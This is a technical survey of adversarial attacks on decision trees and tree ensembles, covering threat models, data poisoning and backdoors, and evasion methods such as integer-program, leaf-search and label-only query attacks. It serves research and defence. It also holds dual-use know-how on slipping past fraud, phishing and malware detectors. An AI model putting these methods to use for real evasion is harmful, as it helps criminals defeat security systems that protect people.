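# Robustness of decision trees to data poisoning and evasion attacks

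## How tree models are trained and what an attacker can change

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a payment exceeds 500 euros. Trees work well on tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks, hospitals and network operators keep much of their information. People usually combine many trees into a tree ensemble, either a random forest, where the trees vote, or a boosted model, where their outputs are added together.

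Some people benefit when a tree model makes a mistake, such as a card thief who wants a payment to pass as normal or a malware writer who wants a program to pass as harmless. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda, 2026) traces evasion research to spam filtering in the early 2000s. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. Most later work dealt with neural networks, and tree models got much less attention.

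Boosted trees long led on tabular data, and they now share the lead with neural networks. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. With each family represented by its best model, boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The boosted trees trained much faster than the conventional networks. The datasets on which they won had more skewed features, and sums of money and packet counts are often skewed.

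### Threshold tests and boxes

Each internal node of a tree holds a feature f and a threshold v. A record x goes left if its value x_f is at most v, and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Mitigating Unfairness and Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Abebe's doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a tree for card fraud that uses two features from the past 24 hours: the number of cities in which the card appeared and the number of transactions. For example, the first node might send cards that appeared in more than 2 cities to a "fraud" leaf. The remaining cards would go to a second node, which tests for at most 20 transactions and leads to a "valid" leaf and a "fraud" leaf.

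On a chart of cities against transactions, this tree divides the plane into three rectangles. With more features, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes. Their sides are always parallel to the axes because each test uses only one feature. The prediction is constant inside each box but can change abruptly at a boundary. A thief operating in one city can avoid being caught by making 20 transactions instead of 21. Ordinary training places each boundary where it best separates the classes, regardless of how close the records are to it.

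### Growing a tree one split at a time

Finding the best possible tree for a dataset is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The usual algorithms therefore build the tree greedily, from the top. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, give a standard version:

1. Put all the training records into one leaf.
2. List the candidate splits. The simplest list pairs every feature with every value that it takes in the data.
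3. Score each candidate by how much purer, in terms of labels, the two new groups are than the old one.
4. Turn the best candidate into a node, and repeat from step 2 on the left and right groups separately.
5. Stop when no split improves purity, or at a limit such as a maximum depth, and let the leaf predict its majority label.

The algorithm never revises a split, even if a different split near the root would have allowed a better tree below it.

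Two measures of impurity are common. Let p be the share of positive records in a group D. Then

Entropy: H(D) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Gini impurity: Gini(D) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Both are zero when all the labels agree and highest at an even mix, where entropy reaches 1 and Gini impurity 0.5. Gini impurity is also the chance that two records drawn at random, with replacement, have different labels. Information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by group size:

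Gain = H(D) − (|D_left| / |D|) · H(D_left) − (|D_right| / |D|) · H(D_right)

The algorithm ID3 uses information gain, its successor C4.5 a normalised form called gain ratio, and CART the Gini measure.

Take eleven records, six positive and five negative. A candidate split sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right. The entropy starts at 0.994. It is 0.722 on the left and 0.918 on the right, so

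Gain = 0.994 − (5/11 × 0.722 + 6/11 × 0.918) = 0.165

Gini impurity falls from 0.496 to a weighted average of 0.388, a gain of 0.108. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every candidate split and keeps the one with the largest gain.

The formula uses only the counts, so an attacker can poison the tree by changing them. If someone relabels one of the four positives on the left as negative, the gain of this split drops from 0.165 to about 0.05. The training algorithm may then choose another split with a gain of 0.1, and everything below the node grows from a different division of the data.

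Trees can also predict numbers. The training algorithm for these regression trees typically chooses splits that reduce the squared error, and each leaf predicts the average target value of the training examples that reach it.

### Random forests and boosting

The trees in a random forest are trained independently. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, and each split is typically chosen from only a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and a majority vote corrects some of them.

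Boosting grows the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects what the current ensemble still gets wrong. XGBoost, a widely used software library for boosting, chooses the tree f_t of round t to minimise an objective that *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, writes as

Σᵢ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + f_t(xᵢ)) + γT + ½λ‖w‖²

Here ŷᵢ is the ensemble's output for record i before the new tree is added, yᵢ is the true label, and l measures the error. The other terms penalise complexity. T is the number of leaves, w holds the leaf values, and γ and λ set the strength of the penalties.

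At prediction time, both kinds of ensemble can take the same form. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) represents an ensemble as the sum of one leaf value from each tree. The ensemble predicts the positive class when the sum exceeds zero. A majority vote fits this form if every leaf holds +1 or −1.

The trees' boxes overlap, and together their boundaries divide the input space into a much finer grid. With ten features and 20 thresholds on each, the grid has 21¹⁰ cells, about 17 trillion. Every input within a cell gets the same prediction, so an exact analysis needs to check only one point per cell. However, there may be far too many cells to check.

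### Why the standard attacks on neural networks fail

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in every feature:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back whenever it strays beyond the permitted distance.

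Gradient-based evasion attacks don't work on a tree ensemble because its output is constant inside each cell, so the gradient there is zero, and at a boundary where the output jumps the gradient does not exist. The usual poisoning attacks have the same problem. They choose the poisoned records by solving an optimisation problem that contains the training problem, and this requires gradients that a tree does not have.

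*SHIELD-IDS* cites uninformative gradients as a reason to add boosted trees to an intrusion detector, but Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that such gradients offer little protection. They attacked an XGBoost model that recognised phishing web addresses with 98.1% accuracy, and averaged its accuracy over attack budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 98.0% against ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, but 36.2% against Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore have made the model seem nearly invulnerable. Giving ZOO up to 200 steps instead of 20 made no difference on this dataset. These are single runs on 300 test inputs, so the decimals mean little, but the gap between the two attacks exceeded 50 percentage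 points on all four security datasets in the study.

### How far an evader may go

No model can withstand an attacker who may replace an input with anything. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and by how much. For evasion attacks, the main part of the threat model is the perturbation set A(x), the set of all altered versions of the input x that the attacker may produce.

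The most common way to define this set is by distance. Suppose that an attacker changes four features by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. The four usual distances measure this as follows:

| Distance | What it measures | Value here | Changes that it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 | Few features, by any amount |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | Few features, with a limit on the total |
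| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | Small changes across more features |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | A small change to every feature at once |

The L∞ limit is especially convenient for trees because it makes the perturbation set a box, and each leaf's region is also a box. A program can therefore check whether the attacker can reach a given leaf of a single tree by comparing intervals one feature at a time.

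A model that is robust under one distance may not be robust under another. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites the hardened boosted trees of Kantchelian and colleagues, which withstood L0 attacks better than ordinary boosted trees but did worse under other distances.

Researchers adopted these distances from work on images, where people don't notice a small L∞ change. Tables of customer or network data have no such natural definition of "small". The features need a common scale before a single ε makes sense, and many combinations of values cannot occur. In network traffic, as Rajhans and Khawarev note, the number of packets constrains the number of bytes. Their attacks ignored such constraints, so some of the altered records may describe traffic that no one could send. A phishing attacker has more freedom because they build the page and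 choose its address. A distance limit can also be too strict, ruling out a large change to one feature that a real attacker could make with no effort.

### An attacker with rules and a budget

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, a paper that introduces a robust learner for trees, replace the distance with a set of rules R and a budget K. Each rule has the form

[a, b] → [δ_l, δ_u], for feature f, at cost k

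Each rule lets the attacker add any amount between δ_l and δ_u to feature f if its value lies between a and b, and each use takes k from the attacker's budget. The attacker may apply rules in any order, and more than once, until the budget runs out. A(x) contains every record the attacker can produce from x by applying these rules within the budget, including x itself.

Unlike a distance, this format can allow a value to rise but not to fall, keep a feature fixed by giving it no rule, and use the precondition [a, b] to limit a change to records where it is plausible. In the paper's experiment on wine quality, for instance, one rule raises the alcohol content by 0.5 percentage points at a cost of 20, but only if the wine is below 11%. Applying the rule twice takes a wine from 10% to 11% at a total cost of 40, while the rule does not apply to a wine at 12%.

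For the census data, where the model predicts whether a person's income is high, the rules and costs are these:

- present "never worked" as working without pay, "divorced" or "separated" as never married, or any occupation as "other service", for 1 unit each
- lower the level of education by one step, for 20 units
- add up to $2,000 to capital gains, for 50 units
- add up to 4 hours to the working week, for 100 units

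The budgets range from 30 to 120 units. With 60 units, an attacker can claim the extra capital gain and make all the 1-unit changes, but cannot change the working hours. With 120 units, the attacker can add the hours and lower the education level by one step, but then has no budget left for other changes. On a third dataset, of credit card defaults, every rule uses 10 units of the budget. One rule lets the attacker lower the September bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars if the bill is between 20,000 and 500,000.

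Calzavara and colleagues chose the features after looking at their importance and distribution, and they set the costs themselves, without measuring how hard it is to lie about a job or alter a wine. The format is more realistic than a distance, but someone who knows how the fraud in question works still has to choose the numbers.

### Changing the training data

A poisoner may be able to add records to the training set, alter the features of existing records, or flip labels, and these attacks require different kinds of access. Adding records is often the easiest, since many models learn from data that outsiders supply, for example by opening an account or uploading a file. Altering the features of existing records requires access to the database or to whatever feeds it. Label flipping changes only the labels. The Timber paper by Calzavara and colleagues gives the example of a rogue mailbox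 whose owner reports spam as legitimate mail, knowing that the provider trains its filter on such reports.

An attacker who controls features may not control labels. If analysts at a security firm label every uploaded file themselves, an attacker can choose a file's contents but not its label. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" poisoning. Whether or not the attacker controls labels, the threat model also needs a budget, usually a maximum number or share of records the attacker can poison. Some proofs, for example, assume that the attacker contributed at most n records.

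Attacks also differ in their aim. An availability attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is unusable. A targeted attack tries to change the predictions for a few chosen inputs, such as the attacker's own loan application. A backdoor attack trains the model to associate a pattern with a label, and the attacker later adds the pattern to any input they want the model to give that label. This requires some control over both the training data and the later inputs. Someone who monitors only overall accuracy will notice a successful availability attack but may miss the other two, because the model can still treat ordinary records as before.

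The Timber paper studies an attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and who can flip up to k labels to reduce overall accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has this complete knowledge. For evasion of a tree ensemble, that means knowing every feature test, threshold and leaf value. In the card fraud example, this attacker sees the limit of 20 transactions and stays just within it. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to study the worst case. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one who can make the same changes.

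A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An output may be a score, such as a 93% probability of fraud, or just a label. A score is more useful to the attacker because it shows whether a change to the input helped even if the label stayed the same. On Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing data, the score-based Square Attack reduced XGBoost's average accuracy to 36.2%, while HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reduced it to 65.3%. The random forest's accuracy was similar under the two attacks, at 79.3% and 80.5% respectively. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different numbers of queries and HopSkipJump ran on only 120 inputs.

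Grey-box attackers fall between these extremes and know part of the system. For example, they may know which features it uses and have similar data, but not know the model itself.

### Measuring robustness

Loss under attack is the loss when every input is replaced by the permitted version that harms the model most:

L^A(h, D) = Σ max ℓ(h(z), y), with the maximum over all z in A(x)

The sum runs over the records (x, y) in the dataset D, h is the model, and ℓ is the loss on one record. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the measure with seven records whose true values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A tree with a single test sends the first three to a leaf that predicts −1 and the other four to a leaf that predicts 2. The total squared error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The attacker can push only the third record across the threshold, which changes its prediction from −1 to 2 and raises its error from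 1 to 4, so the total rises from 2 to 5.

For classifiers, the corresponding measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving an input unchanged is also permitted.

Some papers use a similar name for a different measure. Kantchelian and colleagues define evasion as finding an x′ whose prediction differs from that of x, whether or not the prediction for x was right. A robustness score built on this definition also counts wrong predictions that don't change, so a model that gives every input the same answer would score 100%. For example, suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly. If 70 of those 90 predictions and 8 of the 10 wrong ones stay the same under every permitted change, the model's adversarial accuracy is 70%, but its score under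 this definition is 78%.

Such a constant model can also have fairly high adversarial accuracy. In the census data, 75% of the records belong to one class, so always predicting that class yields 75% accuracy under any attack. In the credit data, the figure is 78%. Reported accuracies need to be compared with these baselines. *TREANT* also reports measures less easily inflated by class imbalance, such as the F1 score averaged over both classes.

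Finally, any particular attack may miss a harmful change, so the accuracy measured against it is only an upper limit on adversarial accuracy. The 98.0% under ZOO and the 36.2% under Square Attack are for the same model, and a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the stated limit changes a given prediction. The share of inputs with both a correct prediction and a certificate is therefore a lower limit on adversarial accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues could compute the exact value for their rule-based attacker because they tried one altered record for every relevant cell of the grid that the attacker could reach. This was slow but feasible on datasets with 12 to 24 features.

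## Finding inputs that mislead a tree ensemble

An attacker who knows a single decision tree can quickly find the smallest change to an input that alters the tree's prediction. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the attacker measures the distance from the input to every box with a different label and moves the input into the nearest one.

The sides of a box are parallel to the axes, so the attacker can deal with each feature separately. Suppose that a box runs from l_j to r_j along feature j. The point z in the box that is nearest to the input x has

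z_j = l_j if x_j lies below the interval, r_j if it lies above, and x_j if it lies inside

In the card fraud tree, the only "valid" box contains cards with at most 2 cities and at most 20 transactions. A thief whose card shows 4 cities and 25 transactions must cut 2 cities and 5 transactions to reach it, which is an L1 distance of 7 and an L∞ distance of 5. If the card shows 1 city and 25 transactions, the thief only needs to cut 5 transactions.

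*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) points out that computing the distance to one box takes time proportional to the number of features d, so computing it for every leaf of a tree with n leaves takes time proportional to d × n. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) removes the factor d by updating the distance on the way down the tree instead of recomputing it from scratch at every leaf.

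### Why many trees are harder than one

To mislead an ensemble, the attacker needs one leaf from each tree, such that the leaf values add up to the wrong answer and the boxes have at least one point in common. Finding such a combination is difficult because even ten trees with eight leaves each allow 8¹⁰ combinations, about a billion. Most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap. Checking one combination is easy, since boxes with parallel sides share a common point whenever every pair of them overlaps.

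Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. It stays NP-complete even if the attacker may change the input as much as they like and only wants some input for which the ensemble's sum is positive. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause at once. Any such formula can become a tree ensemble:

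1. Create one feature per variable, and let x_i > 0.5 mean that variable i is true.
2. Build one tree per clause, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one path through this tree makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path on which x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false.
3. Put the value −m in the leaf at the end of that path, where m is the number of clauses, and put +1 in every other leaf.

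If an input satisfies every clause of a 13-clause formula, the 13 trees add up to 13. If it violates one clause, the sum is 12 − 13 = −1, and each further violation lowers it more. The ensemble's output is therefore positive exactly when the input satisfies the formula, so a fast way to find positive inputs for every ensemble would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

The proof concerns the worst case. An ensemble built from a logical formula looks nothing like one trained on payments, and Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the ensembles people train in practice might be easy to evade. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a restricted class, called large-spread ensembles, designed so that solving the problem takes little more time than reading through the trees.

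### The exact attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest evading input for an ordinary ensemble by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve such programs, and they used Gurobi, a commercial solver.

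Their example is a single tree with two features, x₀ and x₁. The root tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, the next node tests whether x₀ < 1 and leads to leaf 1 (value −2) if true and leaf 2 (value 1) if false. If the root test fails, the next node tests whether x₁ < 1 and leads to leaf 3 (value 1) if true and leaf 4 (value 2) if false. The input (0, 3) ends in leaf 1, so the output is −2 and the prediction is negative. The attacker wants a nearby input x′ with a positive output.

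Each test gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. Here p₀ stands for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1. In a larger ensemble, a test that occurs in several trees has only one variable, so its value is the same in all of them. Each leaf also gets a variable, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 if x′ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

The consistency constraints make these variables describe a real path through the tree:

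p₁ ≤ p₀

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄

The first line holds because a number below 1 is also below 2. The second makes exactly one leaf active. The third requires an input that passes the root test to end in leaf 1 or leaf 2. The last two lines do the same for the lower nodes, but with inequalities, because the input might not reach those nodes. Once every p is 0 or 1, these constraints also force every l to 0 or 1, so the solver needs to try whole-number values only for the tests.

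The misclassification constraint requires the output to change sign:

−2l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

For an ensemble, this sum runs over the leaves of all the trees. (Kantchelian and colleagues print a minus sign before l₃, which contradicts the leaf value in their figure but doesn't affect the solution.)

Finally, the objective expresses the distance from (0, 3) through the predicate variables. This is possible because only the interval in which a feature lies affects the prediction, and the cheapest way into an interval is to stop at its nearest edge. For the number of changed features, the L0 distance, the objective is

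1 − p₁ + p₂

The part 1 − p₁ equals 1 once x₀ has left its original interval, and p₂ equals 1 once x₁ has dropped below 1. For the squared L2 distance, the objective is

4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

The three thresholds divide the plane into six cells, few enough to list:

| Cell | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Leaf | Output | Features changed | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 1, x₁ ≥ 1 (the input's own cell) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
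| x₀ < 1, x₁ < 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ < 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Changing one feature is enough, since raising x₀ from 0 to 1 gives the input (1, 3), which reaches leaf 2. Raising x₀ to 2 also changes only one feature, so the two changes are equally good under the L0 objective, but the first is better under the L2 objective because it is smaller.

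The L∞ distance needs one more variable, b. Constraints keep b at least as large as the change in each feature, and the solver minimises b. The attacker can also give each feature's change its own weight, for example if changing the billing address is harder than changing the amount.

An ensemble with thousands of tests has too many cells for the solver to list them as the table does. The solver first lets the predicate variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. It then splits the problem into two cases by fixing one variable at 0 or 1, computes a new lower bound for each, and drops any case whose bound exceeds the distance of the best evasion found so far. The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. If the solver finishes, its answer is exact, so the same program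 can also prove that no evasion exists within a given distance.

### A faster search that changes one feature at a time

The exact program can take a very long time to solve, so Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a greedy attack for the L0 distance. At each step, the attack makes the single-feature change that moves the ensemble's output furthest towards the other class, and it stops when the prediction flips.

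Symbolic prediction finds the best change to a single feature by walking through each tree only once. It considers records that differ from the current input in at most one feature, without deciding in advance which feature or what value. At each node, it follows every branch that such a record could take and notes what the branch requires. It abandons a branch as soon as two features would have to change. Trying every feature in every interval would instead require running the whole ensemble for each candidate. With 1,000 trees of 15 tests each, that means evaluating all 1,000 trees for up to 15,000 candidates.

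On the toy tree, the walk from (0, 3) reaches leaf 2 if x₀ is between 1 and 2, which raises the output by 3, and leaf 4 if x₀ is at least 2, which raises it by 4. It never reaches leaf 3, which requires changes to both features. The algorithm collects these intervals and gains from all the trees, adds up the gains that apply to the same feature and interval, and picks the largest total. Here it would set x₀ to 2, further than necessary, because it maximizes the gain in output regardless of how far the feature moves.

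The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, rather than to that size multiplied by the number of trees. The attack is fast enough to use during training, and Kantchelian and colleagues used it to produce over 11 million examples for a hardened model. However, it is not guaranteed to find the fewest changes, and it can choose badly when two features help only if they change together.

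### The digit test of 2016 and what came after

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their attacks on models that distinguish a handwritten "2" from a "6" in the MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They trained seven standard models on 11,876 images and attacked 100 test images that all seven classified correctly.

The boosted model, with 1,000 trees, misclassified 0.25% of the test set, and the random forest misclassified 0.20%. A neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a model built from 60 linear classifiers did about equally well. Two logistic regressions had error rates of 1.5%. Despite their accuracy, the tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four distances. The support vector machine seemed the hardest.

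The exact program found the true minimum distance for the trees, and the linear models and the model built from linear classifiers could also be solved exactly. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use approximate attacks, which may have missed closer evasions, so these two models may have been less robust than they seemed. The trees still did worse than the logistic regressions, whose distances were exact.

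The result drew attention to tree ensembles, but it covered one pair of digits and models trained only for accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, later attacked other tree models on the same two digits. For an ordinary boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, the exact program found evasions with an average L∞ distance of 0.065, about 17 of the 255 steps between black and white. For a boosted ensemble trained to be robust, the average was 0.313, almost five times as large, and the L2 distance rose from 0.183 to 0.762. Much of the weakness seen in 2016 therefore came from the training method rather than the form of the trees.

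### Moving between neighbouring combinations of leaves

The exact program took an average of 52 minutes per input on the largest dataset Zhang and colleagues used. Their attack typically takes a fraction of a second, but it is not guaranteed to find the nearest input that misleads the ensemble.

It starts from an input that the ensemble already misclassifies, which it finds by adding random noise to the original and then moving back towards it as far as possible. This input lies in one leaf of each tree. The attack describes it by that combination of leaves, and treats two combinations as neighbours if they differ in only one tree. It then repeats the following steps:

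1. Find the point in the current combination's common box that is closest to the original input.
2. Identify the trees whose leaves hold this point back, because their boxes end exactly there. Only a change in one of these trees can bring the point closer.
3. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes overlap the common box of all the remaining trees.
4. Among the resulting neighbours that the ensemble still misclassifies, move to the one closest to the original input. Stop if none is closer than the current point.

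Each neighbour takes little computation to check. Only one leaf value changes, so the attack subtracts the old value from the sum and adds the new one. On the ten-digit version of MNIST, where 400 trees mattered for each attack, the attack averaged 368 neighbours per step and 159 steps.

Jumping between leaves lets the attack get past points where other methods get stuck. An attack that follows the boundary between the classes can reach a corner where every small move increases the distance, although a better point lies just beyond. Zhang and colleagues give a three-tree example in which such an attack stops because the path to a closer point passes through a corner that is farther away. An attack that changes one feature at a time also gets stuck, because many leaves can be reached only by changing several features together. On MNIST, a version restricted to single-feature moves ended at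 an average L2 distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for moves between leaves.

The attack may still stop short of the nearest evasion, but it can't miss an improvement by failing to combine two swaps in different trees that each bring the point closer but restore the correct prediction. Making both swaps would also restore the correct prediction. Leaf values add up, so if each swap alone moves the sum back across zero, the two together move it even further.

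For random forests, the attack's average L2 distance matched the exact minimum to three decimal places on six of nine datasets. Boosted trees were harder, and on images of clothing the attack's average L∞ distance was 2.15 times the minimum. Measuring robustness with this attack alone would have made that model seem about twice as robust as it was.

### Attacks that only query the model

The exact program and the leaf search both require the complete model. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels can't tell whether a change has helped until the label flips.

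Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, got around this by searching over directions instead of inputs. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + λ · θ/‖θ‖

This is how far the attacker has to go in that direction before the label changes. The attacker can measure it with label queries alone, by taking steps until the label flips and then repeatedly halving the last interval. Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, even for a tree ensemble. The attacker can therefore estimate which way to turn by trying a slightly different direction, with a random vector u and a small number β:

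estimated gradient = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates, turn the direction so that g shrinks, and repeat. They proved that the method converges if g is smooth. For trees it isn't, because their boxes have corners, but the attack worked on them anyway. On boosted trees for HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, the average L2 distance fell from 0.346 after about 4,200 queries to 0.218 after 11,100 and 0.170 after 29,600. On MNIST it fell only from 0.611 to 0.551 between about 5,100 and 32,200 queries.

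Each estimate takes many queries because every measurement of g takes several. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces this to a single query per random vector. The attacker moves the current distance in the slightly different direction and checks the model's label. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is further away. Each query shows only whether g rises or falls, not by how much, but the attacker can combine many of these results to work out how to change direction.

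Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks that use only labels, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, with the leaf search and the exact program. They also included Cube, which changes a few features at random and keeps changes that bring the model's score closer to a mistake. The table gives average L∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the time per input:

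| Attack | What the attacker sees | MNIST distance | MNIST time | HIGGS distance | HIGGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | whole model | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.004 | 52 min |
| Leaf search | whole model | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.004 | 0.04 s |
| Cube | scores | 0.056 | 4.4 s | 0.005 | 0.86 s |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.117 | 28.7 s | 0.012 | 0.16 s |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 0.195 | 3.7 s | 0.009 | 0.47 s |

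The times for HopSkipJump fluctuated a lot, and the exact program ran on only 50 inputs. Sign-OPT needed changes about 14 times as large as the minimum on MNIST and about twice as large as the minimum on HIGGS, which has 28 features instead of 784. Keeping the model secret therefore made much more difference on the MNIST images, at least against these attacks.

### Attacking the same model thousands of times

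Many uses of evasion attacks require evading the same model thousands of times. Measuring adversarial accuracy takes one search per test record, and some hardening methods need an altered copy of every training record. Criminals may also need to evade a model many times. For example, a scammer who runs fake shops has to register many domain names, and some internet registries use models to flag suspicious ones.

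In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that evasions of the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 evasions for each of two models, one for MNIST and one that detects spam web pages. For each model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

Their method therefore lets the attack change only the features that earlier evasions changed most often. All other features keep their values, so many tests have a known outcome and some branches become unreachable. For example, if a person's age is fixed at 55, a node that tests for an age below 50 always sends the record the same way. The method removes such nodes and their unreachable branches, then runs an existing attack on the smaller trees.

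Any evasion of the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, because the altered record follows only branches that both share. If the search fails, there may still be an evasion that changes one of the frozen features. Cascioli and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The "pruned" search uses only the smaller ensemble and misses some evasions. The "mixed" search tries the smaller ensemble for up to 1 second or 0.1 seconds, depending on the attack, and runs the full search if that fails. It therefore finds an evasion whenever the full search would.

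The method first selects the 5% of features that change most often and tests this set on 100 records. If the test doesn't show with 90% confidence that the pruned search misses fewer than a quarter of the evasions, the method enlarges the set to 10%, then 20%, 30% and at most 40%. In the experiments, the sets contained 17% of the features on average, and the pruned search missed an average of 7.5% of the evasions.

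Cascioli and colleagues applied this to the exact program and to Veritas, an approximate attack that builds up a combination of overlapping leaves and looks for the most confident wrong prediction. Veritas was already 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf search of Zhang and colleagues on the four datasets where they compared the two. These are the total times for 10,000 searches in three of the experiments:

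| Attack and model | Dataset | Full search | Pruned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program, XGBoost | MNIST | 23.9 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min |
| Veritas, XGBoost | MNIST | 47.9 s | 19.0 s | 22.4 s |
| Veritas, random forest | vehicle | 42.8 min | 4.7 min | 38.9 min |

Across ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the pruned search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and the mixed search was 4 times as fast. The mixed search can lose its advantage when the smaller ensemble yields no answer, because the full search must then start from the beginning. This happened for a third of the records with the random forest in the last row.

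The ensembles in these experiments had at most 50 trees, and only 25 for random forests attacked with the exact program. The method gave no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, which include many ordinary business tables. The mixed search does not change adversarial accuracy, which depends only on whether an evasion exists, but it can overstate the distance to the nearest evasion, because that evasion may require changing a frozen feature.

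### Altered records that could really exist

All these attacks return a list of feature values, which the attacker must still turn into a real payment or web page. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against neural networks for tabular data, calls the set of possible model inputs the feature space and the set of real objects they describe the problem space. For example, a phisher may find feature values that the model would accept, but still has to make a page that has those values and looks like the bank's.

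A realistic record must satisfy certain rules. Some features, such as a customer's date of birth, cannot change. Others must keep a valid form, such as a whole number or a category from a fixed list. Features can also depend on each other, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts.

The exact program can take in some of these rules directly. A table often stores a category, such as the type of card, as several yes-or-no features of which exactly one is 1. Let p_i stand for x_i < 0.5. With K such features, Kantchelian and colleagues add the constraint

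p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1

so that K − 1 of the features are 0 and one is 1. Relationships between numbers are harder. Suppose that every network packet takes at least 40 bytes, so 100 packets take at least 4,000. If the ensemble has tests at both values, the constraint

p(bytes < 4,000) ≤ p(packets < 100)

rules out 100 or more packets with fewer than 4,000 bytes. It still allows 150 packets with 4,000 bytes, which is just as impossible, because the program only knows on which side of each threshold a value lies. To enforce the rule fully, the program would need additional variables for the values themselves.

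Constraints also hinder attacks that move in small steps. Changing a card's type means setting one feature to 0 and another to 1, so a search that changes one feature at a time has to pass through a record with two types or none. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) introduces an attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. The attack needs only the model's labels and searches for changes under realistic constraints, such as categories that must stay fixed or a limit on how many features may change.

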